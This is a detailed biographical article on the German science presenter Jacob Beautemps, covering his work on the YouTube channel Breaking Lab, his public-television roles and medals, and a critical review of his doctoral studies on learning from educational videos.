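# Jacob Beautemps and the German science channel Breaking Lab

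## Studies, television jobs and the founding of Breaking Lab, to 2019

Jacob Beautemps (born 1993) is a German science presenter and physics-education researcher. Since 2018 he has appeared on Breaking Lab, a German-language YouTube channel about science and technology. The channel had nearly 720,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, according to *It's wonderful to inspire others*, an interview with a short biography. The Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians (GDNÄ) published the interview shortly before giving him a medal. He has also worked as a television presenter for the broadcasters ARD and SWR, written a book about innovations, and earned a doctorate at the University of Cologne on learning from videos.

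Beautemps often covers artificial intelligence (AI), and how he treats it is of interest mainly because of his audience. He told GDNÄ that his videos draw 4.5 million views in an average month. Most of those viewers presumably never read research papers, so they rely on someone to explain new AI systems to them. Beautemps came to this work through physics, teacher training and a job at a television company. Much of the public information about those years comes from Beautemps himself or from the agency that sells his talks, and the accounts conflict in places.

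### From Essen to Cologne

Beautemps grew up in Essen, in the Ruhr region of western Germany. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *How to Make Educational Videos More Effective* (2024), also gives Essen as the place he comes from. After leaving school, he studied physics and social sciences at the University of Cologne, planning to become a teacher. Trainee secondary school teachers in Germany normally study two school subjects and take courses in education. Beautemps told GDNÄ that he ended up in science communication by "complete coincidence".

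Beautemps earned a Master of Education, according to *Jacob Beautemps*, a profile by Premium Speakers, the agency that books him for talks. In Germany, graduates with this degree must also complete a period of supervised work in a school to become fully qualified teachers. None of his published biographies mentions such a period.

The stages of Beautemps's early career overlapped. In October 2019, the technical inspection company TÜV Nord published *Learning in front of the digital tube*, a feature on six YouTube channels about science. It describes him as still studying physics and social sciences to become a teacher, while hosting Breaking Lab and doing research at the university on what makes a good educational video. That research grew into his doctorate.

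### German television and i&u TV

Germany's public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, get most of their money from a levy that almost every household pays, whether or not anyone in it watches. ARD is a network of regional broadcasters, including SWR in the south-west. RTL is a commercial channel funded mainly by advertising.

Both kinds of broadcaster buy many of their programmes from production companies. A production company develops the idea for a show, hires the writers and crew, films it and delivers it to the broadcaster. A student can therefore work on an RTL show for years without ever working for RTL. Beautemps's biographies list his early jobs by programme and channel, and mostly leave out the employer.

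During his studies, Beautemps worked part-time at i&u TV, a production company in Cologne. The name stands for "Information und Unterhaltung" (information and entertainment). Günther Jauch, one of Germany's best-known presenters, founded the company in 2000. According to a biographical sheet from bpb, the German federal agency for civic education, Jauch has presented the quiz *Wer wird Millionär?* since 1999 and presented the RTL magazine show *stern TV* from 1990 to 2011. Beautemps turned 18 in 2011, so any work he did on *stern TV* as a student almost certainly came after Jauch's time as host.

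In a press release about its purchase of the company, KKR (2019) said the company had about 140 staff and produced more than 100 first broadcasts a year, or over 160 hours of television. The company worked for both commercial and public broadcasters, making *stern TV* and several quiz and celebrity shows for RTL, and family shows such as *Klein gegen Groß* for ARD.

### What he did on the early programmes

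Three programmes recur in accounts of his life before YouTube. *1, 2 oder 3* is a long-running ZDF quiz for children, who answer by jumping onto one of three numbered fields. *stern TV* is a weekly magazine of reports and studio interviews. *Nachsitzen*, whose title means "detention", was an RTL show that sent celebrities back to school.

His agency, Premium Speakers, has contradicted itself about what he did there. It has published two English profiles of him that match almost word for word. According to the one already mentioned, he inspired young people for science "behind the camera" on all three programmes. The same sentence in the second profile reads "in front of the camera".

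The first version is very probably correct. Beautemps told GDNÄ that he worked at Jauch's company "always behind the camera", and he had no obvious reason to play down television appearances in an interview about a prize for communication. A biography from the Silbersalz Festival, a science and media festival, describes him as "responsible for scientific topics" at *1, 2 oder 3* and *stern TV* and says he began working on camera in 2018. TÜV Nord, whose 2019 account is the closest to the events, called him an author for television science programmes. In German television, an author researches and writes a report, and often oversees the filming.

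The agency's own text supports this too. Both profiles say that he stepped in front of the camera in 2018 to reach people "even more directly", which makes little sense if he had been on screen all along. The agency also doesn't seem to check its copy closely. Its more recent profile, Premium Speakers' *Dr Jacob Beautemps*, says in one paragraph that he has earned his doctorate and in the next that he is still writing the thesis.

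The mix-up may be an honest mistake, because Beautemps did appear on some of these shows once the channel had made him better known. The two older profiles call him a regular guest on *stern TV* and on *5 gegen Jauch*, an RTL quiz that i&u TV also made. The newer profile's sentence about his work on camera keeps *stern TV* but replaces *1, 2 oder 3* and *Nachsitzen* with *5 gegen Jauch* and the later ARD series *Science for Future*. He therefore seems to have first worked on the staff of *stern TV*, looking after science items, and later appeared as a guest. Nothing in these accounts supports calling him a presenter of any of the three early programmes.

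The biographies give no dates for the jobs and don't credit him with any particular report. It is also unclear whether he worked on *1, 2 oder 3* through i&u TV. KKR's list of the company's best-known shows includes *stern TV* and *Nachsitzen* but not the ZDF quiz. The omission is weak evidence, though, because the list is a selection and, according to the release, i&u TV produced for other major broadcasters too.

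### How the channel began

Breaking Lab started as a job for his employer. Beautemps told GDNÄ that the company asked whether he could set up a YouTube channel, and he did, again working behind the camera. Later someone asked whether he would like to appear in the videos. "At first I said no, not really," he recalled, but he started appearing in them in his mid-twenties.

He had given a more dramatic version a year earlier. In *There can be no science without freedom*, a portrait for deutschland.de, he says that he had never wanted to be in front of a camera, but had to step in when "our YouTube presenter cancelled" because the channel would otherwise have stopped (Krauß, 2024).

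The two accounts are compatible, since he may well have turned the role down once and then accepted it when the presenter dropped out and there was nobody else. They differ in emphasis, as he is persuaded over time in one and fills a gap at short notice in the other. Both are his own recollections from six or seven years later, and no independent account has turned up to decide between them. He sets up the channel only in the GDNÄ interview, and an earlier presenter is mentioned only in the deutschland.de portrait. In both accounts, the channel existed before he appeared on it.

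According to GDNÄ's biography, the channel was founded in 2018, and according to the agency, Beautemps has been on camera since that year. If both are right, Breaking Lab ran without him on screen for less than a year. He was 24 or 25 in 2018, which fits his "mid-twenties".

In 2018 Beautemps became one of the channel's two hosts. TÜV Nord's feature of October 2019 names Philip Häusser and Beautemps as joint hosts, with Häusser first. Häusser was the more experienced presenter and also an AI researcher. In an interview for the Technical University of Munich, Czechofsky (2018) introduced him as a 29-year-old physicist who was writing a doctoral thesis on artificial neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. He had already appeared on science programmes for the commercial channel ProSieben and for ZDF, and he ran his own YouTube channel, Phil's Physics. His speaker biography, Digital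 X's *Dr. Philip Häusser*, lists Breaking Lab among the channels he has presented.

It is not known whether Häusser was the presenter who cancelled. If he was, he did not leave for good, since he was still a host more than a year later. It is also hard to tell when his involvement ended. The notes to a podcast episode, Fulbright Pulse's *Dr. Philip Häusser (Science Communicator and Chief Technical Officer at Ablacon)* (2022), still described him in September 2022 as producing videos for Breaking Lab. But they give the channel "more than 450'000 subscribers", a figure it had already passed by that June, so the text was probably some months old when the episode came out.

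### Who made it and who owns it

The idea for Breaking Lab came from i&u TV, and Beautemps carried it out as a part-time employee. There is no real dispute that they produced the channel together. According to the older agency profiles, he produces it "together with the production company i&u TV", and according to the newer one, the two run it together.

It is less clear who owns the channel. The newer profile calls Breaking Lab "his own YouTube channel", and GDNÄ's biography also calls it his. People say this about any channel with a familiar presenter, so it doesn't show who holds the account, the rights to the name or the income. None of these sources names a legal owner. Beautemps set the channel up for his employer, i&u TV, so it presumably belonged to the company at the start. They may have made a different arrangement since.

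Beautemps told GDNÄ that he has complete freedom in designing his videos and that "no one interferes". That can be true whoever owns the channel, but his own statement is the only evidence for it.

On 29 March 2019 KKR, an American investment firm, announced that it was buying i&u TV, the company behind the channel. CMS (2019), the law firm that advised the seller, gives the company's full name as i&u Information und Unterhaltung TV Produktion GmbH & Co. KG and notes that Jauch would stay on as a presenter and adviser. Neither side disclosed the price. KKR's release names ten of the company's television programmes but does not mention Breaking Lab, which suggests that the young YouTube channel mattered little to the deal.

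KKR combined i&u TV with the film and television companies Tele München Gruppe and Universum Film. The group was trading as Leonine by March 2020, according to TBI Vision's *German studio Leonine launches prodco with comedian Oliver Pocher* (2020). LEONINE Studios' staff page, *People*, now lists the production company as i&u Studios. One of its two managing directors, Christian Meinberger, came from online video. Wiedemann & Berg, a film and television producer that has been part of Leonine since 2020, states that Leonine belongs to the Mediawan Group.

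Breaking Lab therefore came out of commercial German media, unlike some other YouTube channels. TÜV Nord notes that the makers of *Kurzgesagt*, a Munich animation channel, had revived their German-language channel with support from Funk, the public broadcasters' online service. Money from the household levy that funds those broadcasters does not appear in any account of how Breaking Lab began.

### The first videos

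The name plays on *Breaking Bad*, the American series about a chemistry teacher who makes crystal meth. The two hosts took on scientific myths, conspiracy theories and everyday questions. Their topics included whether reading in the dark damages the eyes and whether infrasound (sound too low to hear) from wind turbines is dangerous. Another video covered the "ecological backpack" of an electric car, meaning the resources needed to make and run it.

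The channel also covered artificial intelligence early on. One of the four questions TÜV Nord picked out in its feature was whether AI could make people immortal. TÜV Nord did not name the host who presented that video. Häusser would have been the natural choice, given his thesis, but Beautemps may just as well have done it.

These topics have much in common with Beautemps's earlier work, because a science item for a television magazine like *stern TV* also has to start from something viewers have already wondered about and reach an answer within minutes. The older agency profiles, from when the channel had about 252,000 subscribers, show the range widening to climate adaptation, the theory of relativity and a world in which everyone is vegan. They also stress that the videos back each statement with a source.

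The channel passed 100,000 subscribers in December 2019, less than two years after it started. That was a respectable number for a German science channel, but far below the largest ones. Two months earlier, TÜV Nord had put *maiLab*, the channel of the chemist Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim, at 500,000 subscribers, and *Kurzgesagt*, which publishes mainly in English, at almost ten million. Breaking Lab took another two and a half years to reach 500,000.

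## Breaking Lab's format and audience, and his work as a television presenter, 2020 to 2026

By autumn 2021, Breaking Lab appeared to outsiders to have one presenter. Siebert (2021), in *Thirst for knowledge*, recommended the channel to readers of deutschland.de, a website that presents Germany to people abroad. She mentioned only Beautemps, in the yellow hoodie that had become his trademark, though his co-host Philip Häusser may still have been involved. The channel's emphasis had moved from myths and everyday puzzles to new technology, and Siebert listed it under the heading "Physics for a green future".

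Siebert also passed on his motto, a saying often attributed to Albert Einstein, that anyone who can't explain a thing doesn't understand it well enough. Premium Speakers calls the quotation "supposed". Breaking Lab promises a source for every statement.

### How a video is made

Beautemps told GDNÄ that he likes topics that will matter in the future, and topics that people argue about a lot but hardly anyone has looked into properly. He wants both kinds to relate to viewers' own lives. A year earlier he had told Krauß that a topic should be "of value to the community and to society". These criteria are broad, and examples in the two interviews include solar power, hydrogen-powered aircraft, nuclear fusion, the polio vaccine and electricity from rain.

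Nobody is an expert in all the subjects the channel covers. When GDNÄ's interviewer asked how he manages, Beautemps pointed to his editorial team, which had five members in late 2025, apparently including himself. They publish two videos a week, about a hundred a year, plus regular livestreams. If all five worked full-time on the videos alone, each video would get about twelve days of one person's work, from first reading to final edit. That should be enough to read the main studies on a question, but it leaves little time to learn a field well enough to notice what they omit. Beautemps did not mention asking outside specialists to check scripts.

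His main safeguard is citation. He said he bases every video on studies and "other reputable sources" and cites them as a scientific paper would. He says viewers are hardly ever hostile, and when they are, he refers them to those sources instead of arguing. Television science items rarely give viewers such detailed sources. Still, a source list only helps the people who open it, and a video can cite a laboratory study accurately but mislead viewers by being far too hopeful about when the product will go on sale.

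Beautemps says he corrects his mistakes in one of the next videos, and he thinks this builds trust. It probably does among regular viewers, but people who find the original video through a search a year later may never see the correction unless he also adds a note to the original. He didn't say whether he does. The policy sounds right, but his description is the only evidence of how it works. He gave no example of a mistake and said only that he hadn't made any major ones so far.

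### The heat-pump video

When GDNÄ asked Beautemps about his choice of topics, he gave the heat pump as an example. He said there was a lot of debate about it and most people "didn't even know ...", so he responded with a video of almost 20 minutes. He was probably referring to the debate in 2023, when the German government's plan to make most new heating systems run largely on renewable energy led to months of political argument.

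The principle is the same as in a refrigerator. A heat pump collects heat from the outside air, the ground or water and moves it indoors:

- Outside, a liquid with a very low boiling point takes up heat and evaporates, even in cold weather.
- An electric compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it much hotter.
- The hot vapour passes its heat to the water in the heating system and turns back into liquid.
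- A valve lowers the pressure, the liquid cools down, and the cycle starts again.

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat rather than produce all of it, so one kilowatt-hour of electricity can deliver three or more kilowatt-hours of heat. The ratio falls when it is colder outside or when the radiators need hotter water. Much of the argument about old, badly insulated houses is about the need for hotter water, so people can hardly judge it without knowing how a heat pump works. Heat pumps fit Beautemps's criteria well because they were in the news, people were confused about them, and they affected heating bills.

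Beautemps said that more than 1.2 million people watched the video. YouTube counts views rather than people, so the number of people was presumably lower, and some may not have watched all 20 minutes. But the figure is well above the channel's number of subscribers, then or since. Unless a great many subscribers watched it repeatedly, the video must have reached many people who did not follow the channel.

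### The audience in numbers

Breaking Lab grew from 100,000 subscribers in December 2019 to 500,000 in June 2022, gaining about 13,300 a month. Over the next 42 months, to the end of 2025, it added just under 220,000, or about 5,200 a month, so average growth fell by around 60 per cent. If the earlier period is counted from the channel's launch in 2018, its average is between 9,000 and 12,000 a month, depending on the launch month, which is still about twice the later rate.

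According to the German Physical Society's press release *YouTube-Star und Wissensvermittler erhält Preis für herausragende Wissenschaftskommunikation* (2024), the channel had passed 600,000 subscribers by late June 2024. This fits the slower pace of the later period. The highest count so far, over 724,000, comes from Premium Speakers' undated profile.

The reason growth slowed is unclear. The years of fast growth overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand for science videos in German was unusually high. Siebert reported that a video about the pandemic on Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim's *maiLab* was the most successful German YouTube video of 2020, with 6.6 million views. Breaking Lab may have benefited from the same interest. It may also have already reached many of the German speakers who like this kind of video.

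The channel's audience did not shrink when its growth slowed. According to the notes for *Inspiring the youth with Jacob Beautemps*, a podcast episode from the laboratory supplier Starlab, the channel had "over three million views a month". A directory entry that covers both this episode and Starlab's *Colours of science with Klaus Ambos* appears to date the figure to April 2022. By late 2025 Beautemps put the monthly average at 4.5 million. Views rose by up to half and subscribers by a little under half, so the channel got roughly six views a month per subscriber at both times. The comparison is rough because neither figure comes with a definition or an averaging period.

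Dividing the 4.5 million by the eight or nine videos published each month also doesn't give a typical audience per video. Old videos keep collecting views for years, and a few very popular ones can account for much of a channel's total.

Subscriber counts have bigger gaps. Subscribing is free and takes one click, and people who lose interest often stay subscribed. Many others watch without ever subscribing. The count doesn't show viewers' age, schooling or country, or whether they learned anything or believed what they heard. Adding up the counts of several channels would also count some people more than once, because the audiences overlap. Beautemps told GDNÄ that people who watch one of Nguyen-Kim's videos often watch one of his afterwards, and vice versa. He sees this as an advantage over television, where presenters have to compete for airtime.

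### Science for Future and Tigerenten Club

Beautemps also returned to television, this time as a presenter for the public broadcasters.

*Science for Future*, a documentary series for SWR, appeared in ARD's online video library, the ARD Mediathek, in the summer of 2022. The television database TheTVDB lists three half-hour episodes, all dated 4 August 2022. Their titles are questions about how to get carbon dioxide back out of the air, what people will eat in the future, and whether recycling needs reinventing. The Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft said the last episode was about new ways to recycle plastic waste.

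He was the guide in the series. In TheTVDB's description, the "Science YouTuber" goes on an expedition and shows viewers "smart" solutions. This is close to what he does on Breaking Lab, which is evidently why SWR wanted him. The descriptions don't give an age group, but the subjects and the length suggest that the series was meant for teenagers and adults. TheTVDB lists it as ended after three episodes.

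At least in outline, the framing leaves out the difficulties of taking carbon dioxide out of the air. It is possible, but the gas makes up only about 0.04 per cent of air, so a machine has to process an enormous amount of air to collect a tonne, which takes a lot of energy. Whether this is a smart solution depends on the cost, the source of the energy and whether people treat it as a reason to go on emitting. An episode with a cheerful title can still cover all of this, so the description doesn't show how critical the series was.

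*Tigerenten Club* is a children's programme on ARD and KiKA, the children's channel that ARD and ZDF run together. According to the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft, Beautemps has been a regular guest since 2021 as the show's "Science Buddy". He contributes science items but doesn't host. KiKA is for children from about three to thirteen, and the programme is mainly for those of school age. They are probably much younger than the audience for a 20-minute video on heating technology.

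Beautemps also presented a live show at IdeenExpo 2024, an event in Hanover that tries to interest young people in science and technology, where he used nitrogen to make ice. He told GDNÄ that he uses what he learns from the television professionals he works with in his videos. He still prefers YouTube, which he called "uncomplicated, fast and flexible".

### Bill Gates and an English-language channel

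In 2023 Beautemps interviewed Bill Gates, whose foundation is a major funder of the international campaign to eradicate polio. According to the Gates Foundation's *Bill Gates talks with polio survivors*, Gates met polio survivors and their families on a trip to Brussels, and Beautemps hosted the conversation. One survivor, Julius Mvenyi Ntobuah, recalled that he could only crawl, and that others stared at him and imitated him.

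This was remarkable access for a YouTuber with a team of five. Beautemps's position differed from that of a reporter who seeks out a powerful person to question, because the foundation used the meeting to make its own case for eradication. That case is strong, and a presenter can support it without giving up any independence. A harder question about the campaign is why polio has returned to places that had got rid of it. The foundation links to an article on this from the same page, but neither the foundation nor GDNÄ mentions whether Beautemps raised the subject with Gates.

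By October 2024 he had also started an English-language channel, The German Science Guy, where he and his team cover the future of energy, mobility and the environment for an international audience. "Science is global and international," he told Krauß. Far more people can also follow a video in English than in German. In *Germany's leading science influencers*, Krauß (2025) listed Breaking Lab beside two channels that publish in English: that of the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, with 1.7 million subscribers, and *Kurzgesagt*, with 24.1 million. Krauß wrote that Beautemps had followers "far beyond Germany's borders" but gave no figure for either of his channels. Premium Speakers still lists German as the only language he gives talks in.

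### Two medals

In June 2024 the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft, Germany's professional body for physicists, announced that it would give Beautemps its medal for science journalism in Bad Honnef on 8 November. The society has around 55,000 members, and Beautemps had been one since 2021. It honoured him for explaining current physics that matters to society, especially to a young audience. Its president, Klaus Richter, praised him for sharing enthusiasm for physics online. Earlier winners include the astronaut Alexander Gerst and the children's programme *Die Sendung mit der Maus*. A year later the Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft (2025) listed Beautemps among the past winners.

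GDNÄ then awarded Beautemps its Lorenz Oken Medal, named after the naturalist who founded the society in 1822. According to GDNÄ's *Lorenz-Oken-Medaille für Jacob Beautemps*, the society's vice-president, Heribert Hofer, presented the medal at a conference on science communication in Stuttgart on 3 December 2025. Two members of the society's youth network, a first-semester medical student and a recent school leaver who planned to study physics, gave the speech in Beautemps's honour. Beautemps then spoke about using social media well and advised his listeners to start from the questions their audience actually has.

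The medals are good evidence that scientists respect his work, but weaker evidence that his videos are accurate, because neither society described checking any of them. Both societies stressed how well he reaches young people, but neither published figures on his viewers' ages. The two speakers in Stuttgart were young, but GDNÄ had picked them from its own network to represent the target audience.

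### Optimism and free research

Beautemps told GDNÄ that many people in Germany are currently too pessimistic. He considers the country highly innovative and thinks the public sees too little of this. One of the talks he offers through Premium Speakers is advertised as a look "beyond the headlines" at a positive future, and he takes the same view in his 2025 book.

Part of his case is that showing solutions motivates people. He told GDNÄ that viewers have written to say that a video got them interested in renewable energy and that they now study it. He has also gone back to a start-up he once reported on and met employees who had first heard of the company through him. If pessimism keeps people from working on solutions, showing them solutions has some value even when a particular one fails.

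His examples are less convincing as evidence about the future. A channel about innovations picks the ones that look promising, and a viewer who sees a hundred of them a year could easily conclude that most will succeed. Many new technologies that work in a laboratory turn out to be too expensive or too hard to make in large numbers. Hossenfelder's channel has nearly the opposite bias, since Krauß described her as taking a critical look at hyped theories and research trends. Beautemps sometimes goes back to a company later, which is a good way to correct for his channel's bias, but viewers would learn more if he did it systematically and included companies that had closed.

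His reports can evidently help a company find staff, so it is important to know how he chooses the companies and whether any of them pay. GDNÄ's interviewer did not ask how the channel earns money.

The same issue would arise with an award for innovations made in Germany that Beautemps was planning in late 2025. He wanted to launch it in 2026 with other science communicators, with categories such as medicine, energy and mobility. The Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovations, a government body that funds risky new technology, was to help pick the most convincing entries. The communicators would then present these in videos, and their audiences would vote. Beautemps was still looking for partners at the time and asking companies and scientific institutions for support, so the interview is evidence only of a plan. The award would need a rule to keep its sponsors apart from its candidates.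 A public vote would also favour inventions that look good in a short video.

Beautemps told Krauß that researchers should be able to work without restrictions from politics or business, because many great inventions were "not developed deliberately" and came out of flexible, creative work. He also said that disinformation is a growing threat made worse by social media and artificial intelligence, and that people need to learn to use media without falling for false news.

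The argument combines two freedoms. Germany's constitution protects researchers from a state that would forbid a question or dictate the answer, and the case for that protection doesn't depend on whether the research leads to an invention. His point about unplanned discoveries instead supports paying scientists to follow their curiosity. The record of that approach is mixed. X-rays were discovered by accident, but the first polio vaccine came out of a campaign that raised money to develop one.

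## Doctoral research on learning from YouTube videos, to 2024

In November 2024 Beautemps completed a doctorate in physics education at the University of Cologne. He told GDNÄ that he did it "out of pure curiosity", because he wanted to know why people use educational videos and what makes the videos successful. André Bresges, a professor at Cologne's institute for physics education, supervised him. In his thesis acknowledgements, Beautemps says that Bresges's encouragement motivated him to start the doctorate.

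The thesis brings together three published papers, all with Beautemps as lead author, and ends with a short look at generative AI. Most earlier research dealt with videos for formal learning, where a school or university course sets the topic. Beautemps concentrated on informal educational videos, which people choose to watch in their own time, without a curriculum or grades. He hoped to give video makers practical advice and find out what schools could learn from videos that people watch for pleasure.

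One of two psychological ideas important to this research is the parasocial relationship, a viewer's one-sided feeling of knowing a person on screen. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956 with television in mind. A presenter talks to the camera as if to a single person, and after many hours the viewer may come to see the presenter as a kind of friend. The feeling tends to be stronger when the presenter seems likeable and authentic and shares the viewer's opinions.

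The other idea is cognitive load, the mental effort that learning takes. People can process only a little new information at a time. Some of the effort comes from the subject itself, because the learner has to connect several ideas at once (intrinsic load), and some comes from connecting those ideas with existing knowledge (germane load). Distracting music or needlessly difficult words add effort that doesn't help anyone learn (extraneous load), so a good video keeps them to a minimum.

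### What viewers say they want

The first paper, *What Comprises a Successful Educational Science YouTube Video* (Beautemps and Bresges, 2021), reports a 48-question survey of people who watch science videos in their free time. Professional YouTubers and Breaking Lab viewers supplied ideas for the questions. In October and November 2019, Breaking Lab and four other German science channels invited their audiences to take part. More than 5,000 people did, and the analysis covers the 3,881 who finished the questionnaire.

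Beautemps and Bresges grouped the results under six elements:

| Element | Examples of viewers' answers |
|---|---|
| Structure | 86 per cent found it important that a video names its topic at the start, and 80 per cent wanted a conclusion |
| Reliability | 73 per cent found it important that a video cites sources |
| Quality | Viewers rated good sound as more important than a good picture |
| Community integration | Half found it important that makers take up viewers' suggestions |
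| Presenter | 49 per cent sometimes watch a video just because they like the YouTuber |
| Topic | 92 per cent watch to learn more about a topic that interests them |

They then condensed the findings into a checklist of 17 rules for video makers. Their advice includes naming the topic early, repeating important facts and finishing with a conclusion. Half the viewers mostly watched on a phone, so makers should avoid long passages of text on screen. They should also avoid clickbait titles, which promise more than the video delivers and annoyed 69 per cent of viewers. Most viewers wanted an expert to take up no more than a quarter of a video, and summaries by the presenter were more popular than interviews.

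This sensible advice comes from people who already liked science videos enough to answer 48 questions about them. About 88 per cent were male, and 84 per cent described themselves as interested or very interested in science. Beautemps told GDNÄ that he had studied around five thousand "adults", but the youngest participant was nine and the median age was 18. The survey largely missed people who find science videos boring, and they are the people a video maker most needs to hear from to reach a wider audience.

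The survey also measured what viewers said they liked, which can differ from what they watch. For example, 84 per cent thought the ideal length was between 7 and 15 minutes, but Beautemps's popular heat-pump video was longer. To find out which features make a video successful, he would have needed to compare the features of many videos with their viewing figures, or show different versions to different people.

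Nearly three-quarters of the viewers surveyed wanted a video to cite sources, but only 35 per cent said they look at them, and 57 per cent said they don't. The true share who check is probably lower, since people like to appear careful. Beautemps and Bresges (2021) warned that a video maker could therefore appear reliable just by adding a list of sources, accurate or not.

The results on presenters are mixed. Almost half of the participants sometimes watched for the person, yet when they ranked five visual elements by importance, 39 per cent put footage of the speaker last. Real footage of the topic came first most often, followed by animations. Participants also saw photographs of a young man, a young woman, an old man and an old woman, and chose whose video they would watch. The young man got 78 per cent of the votes, from women as well as men. Because there was only one photograph of each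 type, the result does not show whether participants preferred young men in general or just liked that picture.

### Does it help to feel close to the presenter?

Viewers evidently cared about presenters, so Beautemps next studied whether a parasocial relationship helps people learn. For *The influence of the parasocial relationship on the learning motivation* (2022), he and Bresges tested people before and after they watched a video of about four and a half minutes in which Beautemps himself presented Newton's laws.

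The video began with interviews in which people predicted which of two balls would hit the ground first. Most chose the heavier one. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier ball, but a heavier ball also needs more force to speed it up. The two effects cancel, so both balls land together as long as air resistance is negligible. Experiments and short animations then showed why the intuitive answer was wrong.

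Science and technology channels again recruited the participants. Beautemps and Bresges removed 1,512 people who hadn't finished or had taken less than five minutes, which left 2,643. Before the video, participants answered seven physics questions and a questionnaire on their motivation. Afterwards they answered the physics questions again and rated 20 statements about the presenter, including that he seemed like an old friend and that they missed him when he was on holiday.

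The average physics score rose from 3.8 to 4.7 out of seven. Researchers often express such a gain as Cohen's d, which compares it with how widely people's scores vary:

d = (average score after − average score before) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If a class averages 10 points before a lesson and 12 afterwards, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the pupils had been more alike at the start, with a standard deviation of 2, the same gain would give a d of 1. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

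Beautemps and Bresges (2022) reported an effect size (d) of 0.65 for the video. They evidently divided the average gain of 0.85 points by the standard deviation of the individual gains, 1.3. Researchers do use this method, but the formula in Beautemps's thesis divides by the standard deviation of the scores before the video, 1.9, which gives about 0.44. The study had no comparison group that took both tests without watching the video, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice.

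The main question was whether people who felt closer to the presenter learned more. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. (Negative values mean that one falls as the other rises.) These were the correlations with the strength of the parasocial relationship:

| Measure | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
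| Learning gain | 0.039 | No |
| Interest in the topic | 0.187 | Yes |
| Seeing the task as a challenge | 0.110 | Yes |
| Fear of failure | 0.073 | Yes |
| Expecting to succeed | 0.063 | Yes |

With thousands of participants, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant, so the size of the correlations is more informative than their significance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 3.5 per cent for interest, the strongest result, and under 0.2 per cent for learning. Among men alone, the correlation of 0.052 with learning was just significant, but too weak to have any practical importance.

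The correlation with interest was higher among women (0.250) than among men (0.179), and the gap was wider for challenge (0.209 against 0.098). The paper treats these as real differences between the sexes, but this part of the analysis included only 251 women, and neither gap is statistically significant by a standard test.

The link with motivation doesn't show that liking a presenter makes people more motivated. Someone who already loves physics could easily watch more science videos, see more of Beautemps and so feel that they know him. A better test would assign people at random to a familiar or an unfamiliar presenter. In an earlier experiment by Alexis Lauricella and colleagues, 21-month-old children learned better from a character they knew than from one they didn't, but this may not apply to teenagers watching physics videos.

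The lack of a correlation with learning also doesn't prove that the relationship never helps. Many participants already knew the material, and the 11 per cent who got every question right before the video could not improve their scores. The correlation with learning covers only 1,704 people, and the paper doesn't explain why it excludes more than 900 others. Most importantly, a parasocial relationship could help mainly by bringing people back for more videos, which can't be tested with a single short video.

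That long-term effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it here. In the abstract of his thesis, Beautemps nevertheless calls parasocial interactions a crucial factor in motivation, "thereby facilitating deeper learning". This claim goes well beyond his results, which show a weak link with motivation and almost none with learning.

### A presenter inside an animation

The last study, *Enhancing Learning Through Animated Video* (Beautemps, Bresges and Becker-Genschow, 2024), examined whether a presenter should appear inside an animation. It compared two versions of a video about the seasons. Both had the same soundtrack, but only one showed a presenter standing in the animated scene.

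The seasons are a good topic for such a test because many people wrongly think summer is warmer when the Earth is closer to the Sun. The main cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23.5 degrees. In summer the Sun's rays arrive at a steeper angle, which concentrates their energy on a smaller area, and the days are longer.

The participants were 32 future physics teachers with an average age of 23.9. They took a test before and after the video, and while they watched, an eye tracker used infrared light and cameras to record where they were looking. The researchers had marked the parts of the picture that viewers needed to see to understand the explanation, and measured how long the participants looked at those parts.

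People learned from both versions, but the effect size was larger for the animation without a presenter. Its viewers also spent more time looking at the important parts of the picture. Beautemps attributes this to cognitive load, because the presenter is one more thing to look at and splits viewers' attention. But in the passages where the presenter used hand gestures, viewers of the version with a presenter looked more at the important parts.

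This suggests that a presenter in an animation should either point at something or be left out. The evidence is thin, though. If the researchers divided the 32 participants equally, each group had only 16 people. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which would be a huge effect for a change in a video's design. The difference in learning could therefore be due to chance. Future physics teachers may also need less help than most viewers working out where to look.

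Research by others partly supports the finding on attention. In *Onscreen presence of instructors in video lectures affects learners’ neural synchrony*, learners spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the slides when an instructor was visible, although the total time they spent on the slides did not differ significantly. The evidence that gestures help is less clear. Meier (2023), in *Do social cues in instructional videos affect attention allocation*, showed 71 people videos with or without cues from an instructor's gaze and gestures. The cues made no difference to learning in the main analysis and helped only in an exploratory analysis that accounted for prior knowledge.

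Ng and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Instructor Presence Formats*, point out that an instructor may distract from the material, but that learning is also deeply social, which is a reason to keep the presenter. An animation without a presenter could teach slightly more per minute and still do worse overall if fewer people chose to watch it. The future teachers watched as part of a study, so the experiment couldn't measure whether a presenter attracts more viewers.

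### His advice on explaining science

Beautemps now passes on some of these lessons in talks. He told GDNÄ that the rules from his survey also apply to giving a presentation or teaching a course. That may well be true, but he only asked people about YouTube videos, and the 2021 paper left the study of schools to later research.

He recommends working with questions, and especially raising common misconceptions in order to correct them. Without this, he said, experiments had found "hardly any learning effect". His own studies can't confirm that, because the video on Newton's laws and both versions of the video on the seasons dealt with misconceptions, so no group saw the same explanation without them. In his thesis he relies on a 2007 study by Derek Muller (who later created the YouTube channel Veritasium) and colleagues, which found that including misconceptions can improve learning from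 videos. Of all his advice, raising misconceptions has the most direct support from experiments on learning, although other researchers ran them.

He also advises speakers to introduce themselves, explain their expertise and say where their information comes from, to create trust. Viewers in his survey wanted sources but cared much less about credentials. Only 29 per cent found it important that a presenter has a scientific degree, and 35 per cent found it unimportant. Stating one's expertise is still good practice, since it helps viewers judge a claim even if they never asked for it. None of the three studies tested whether it also makes viewers trust the speaker more.

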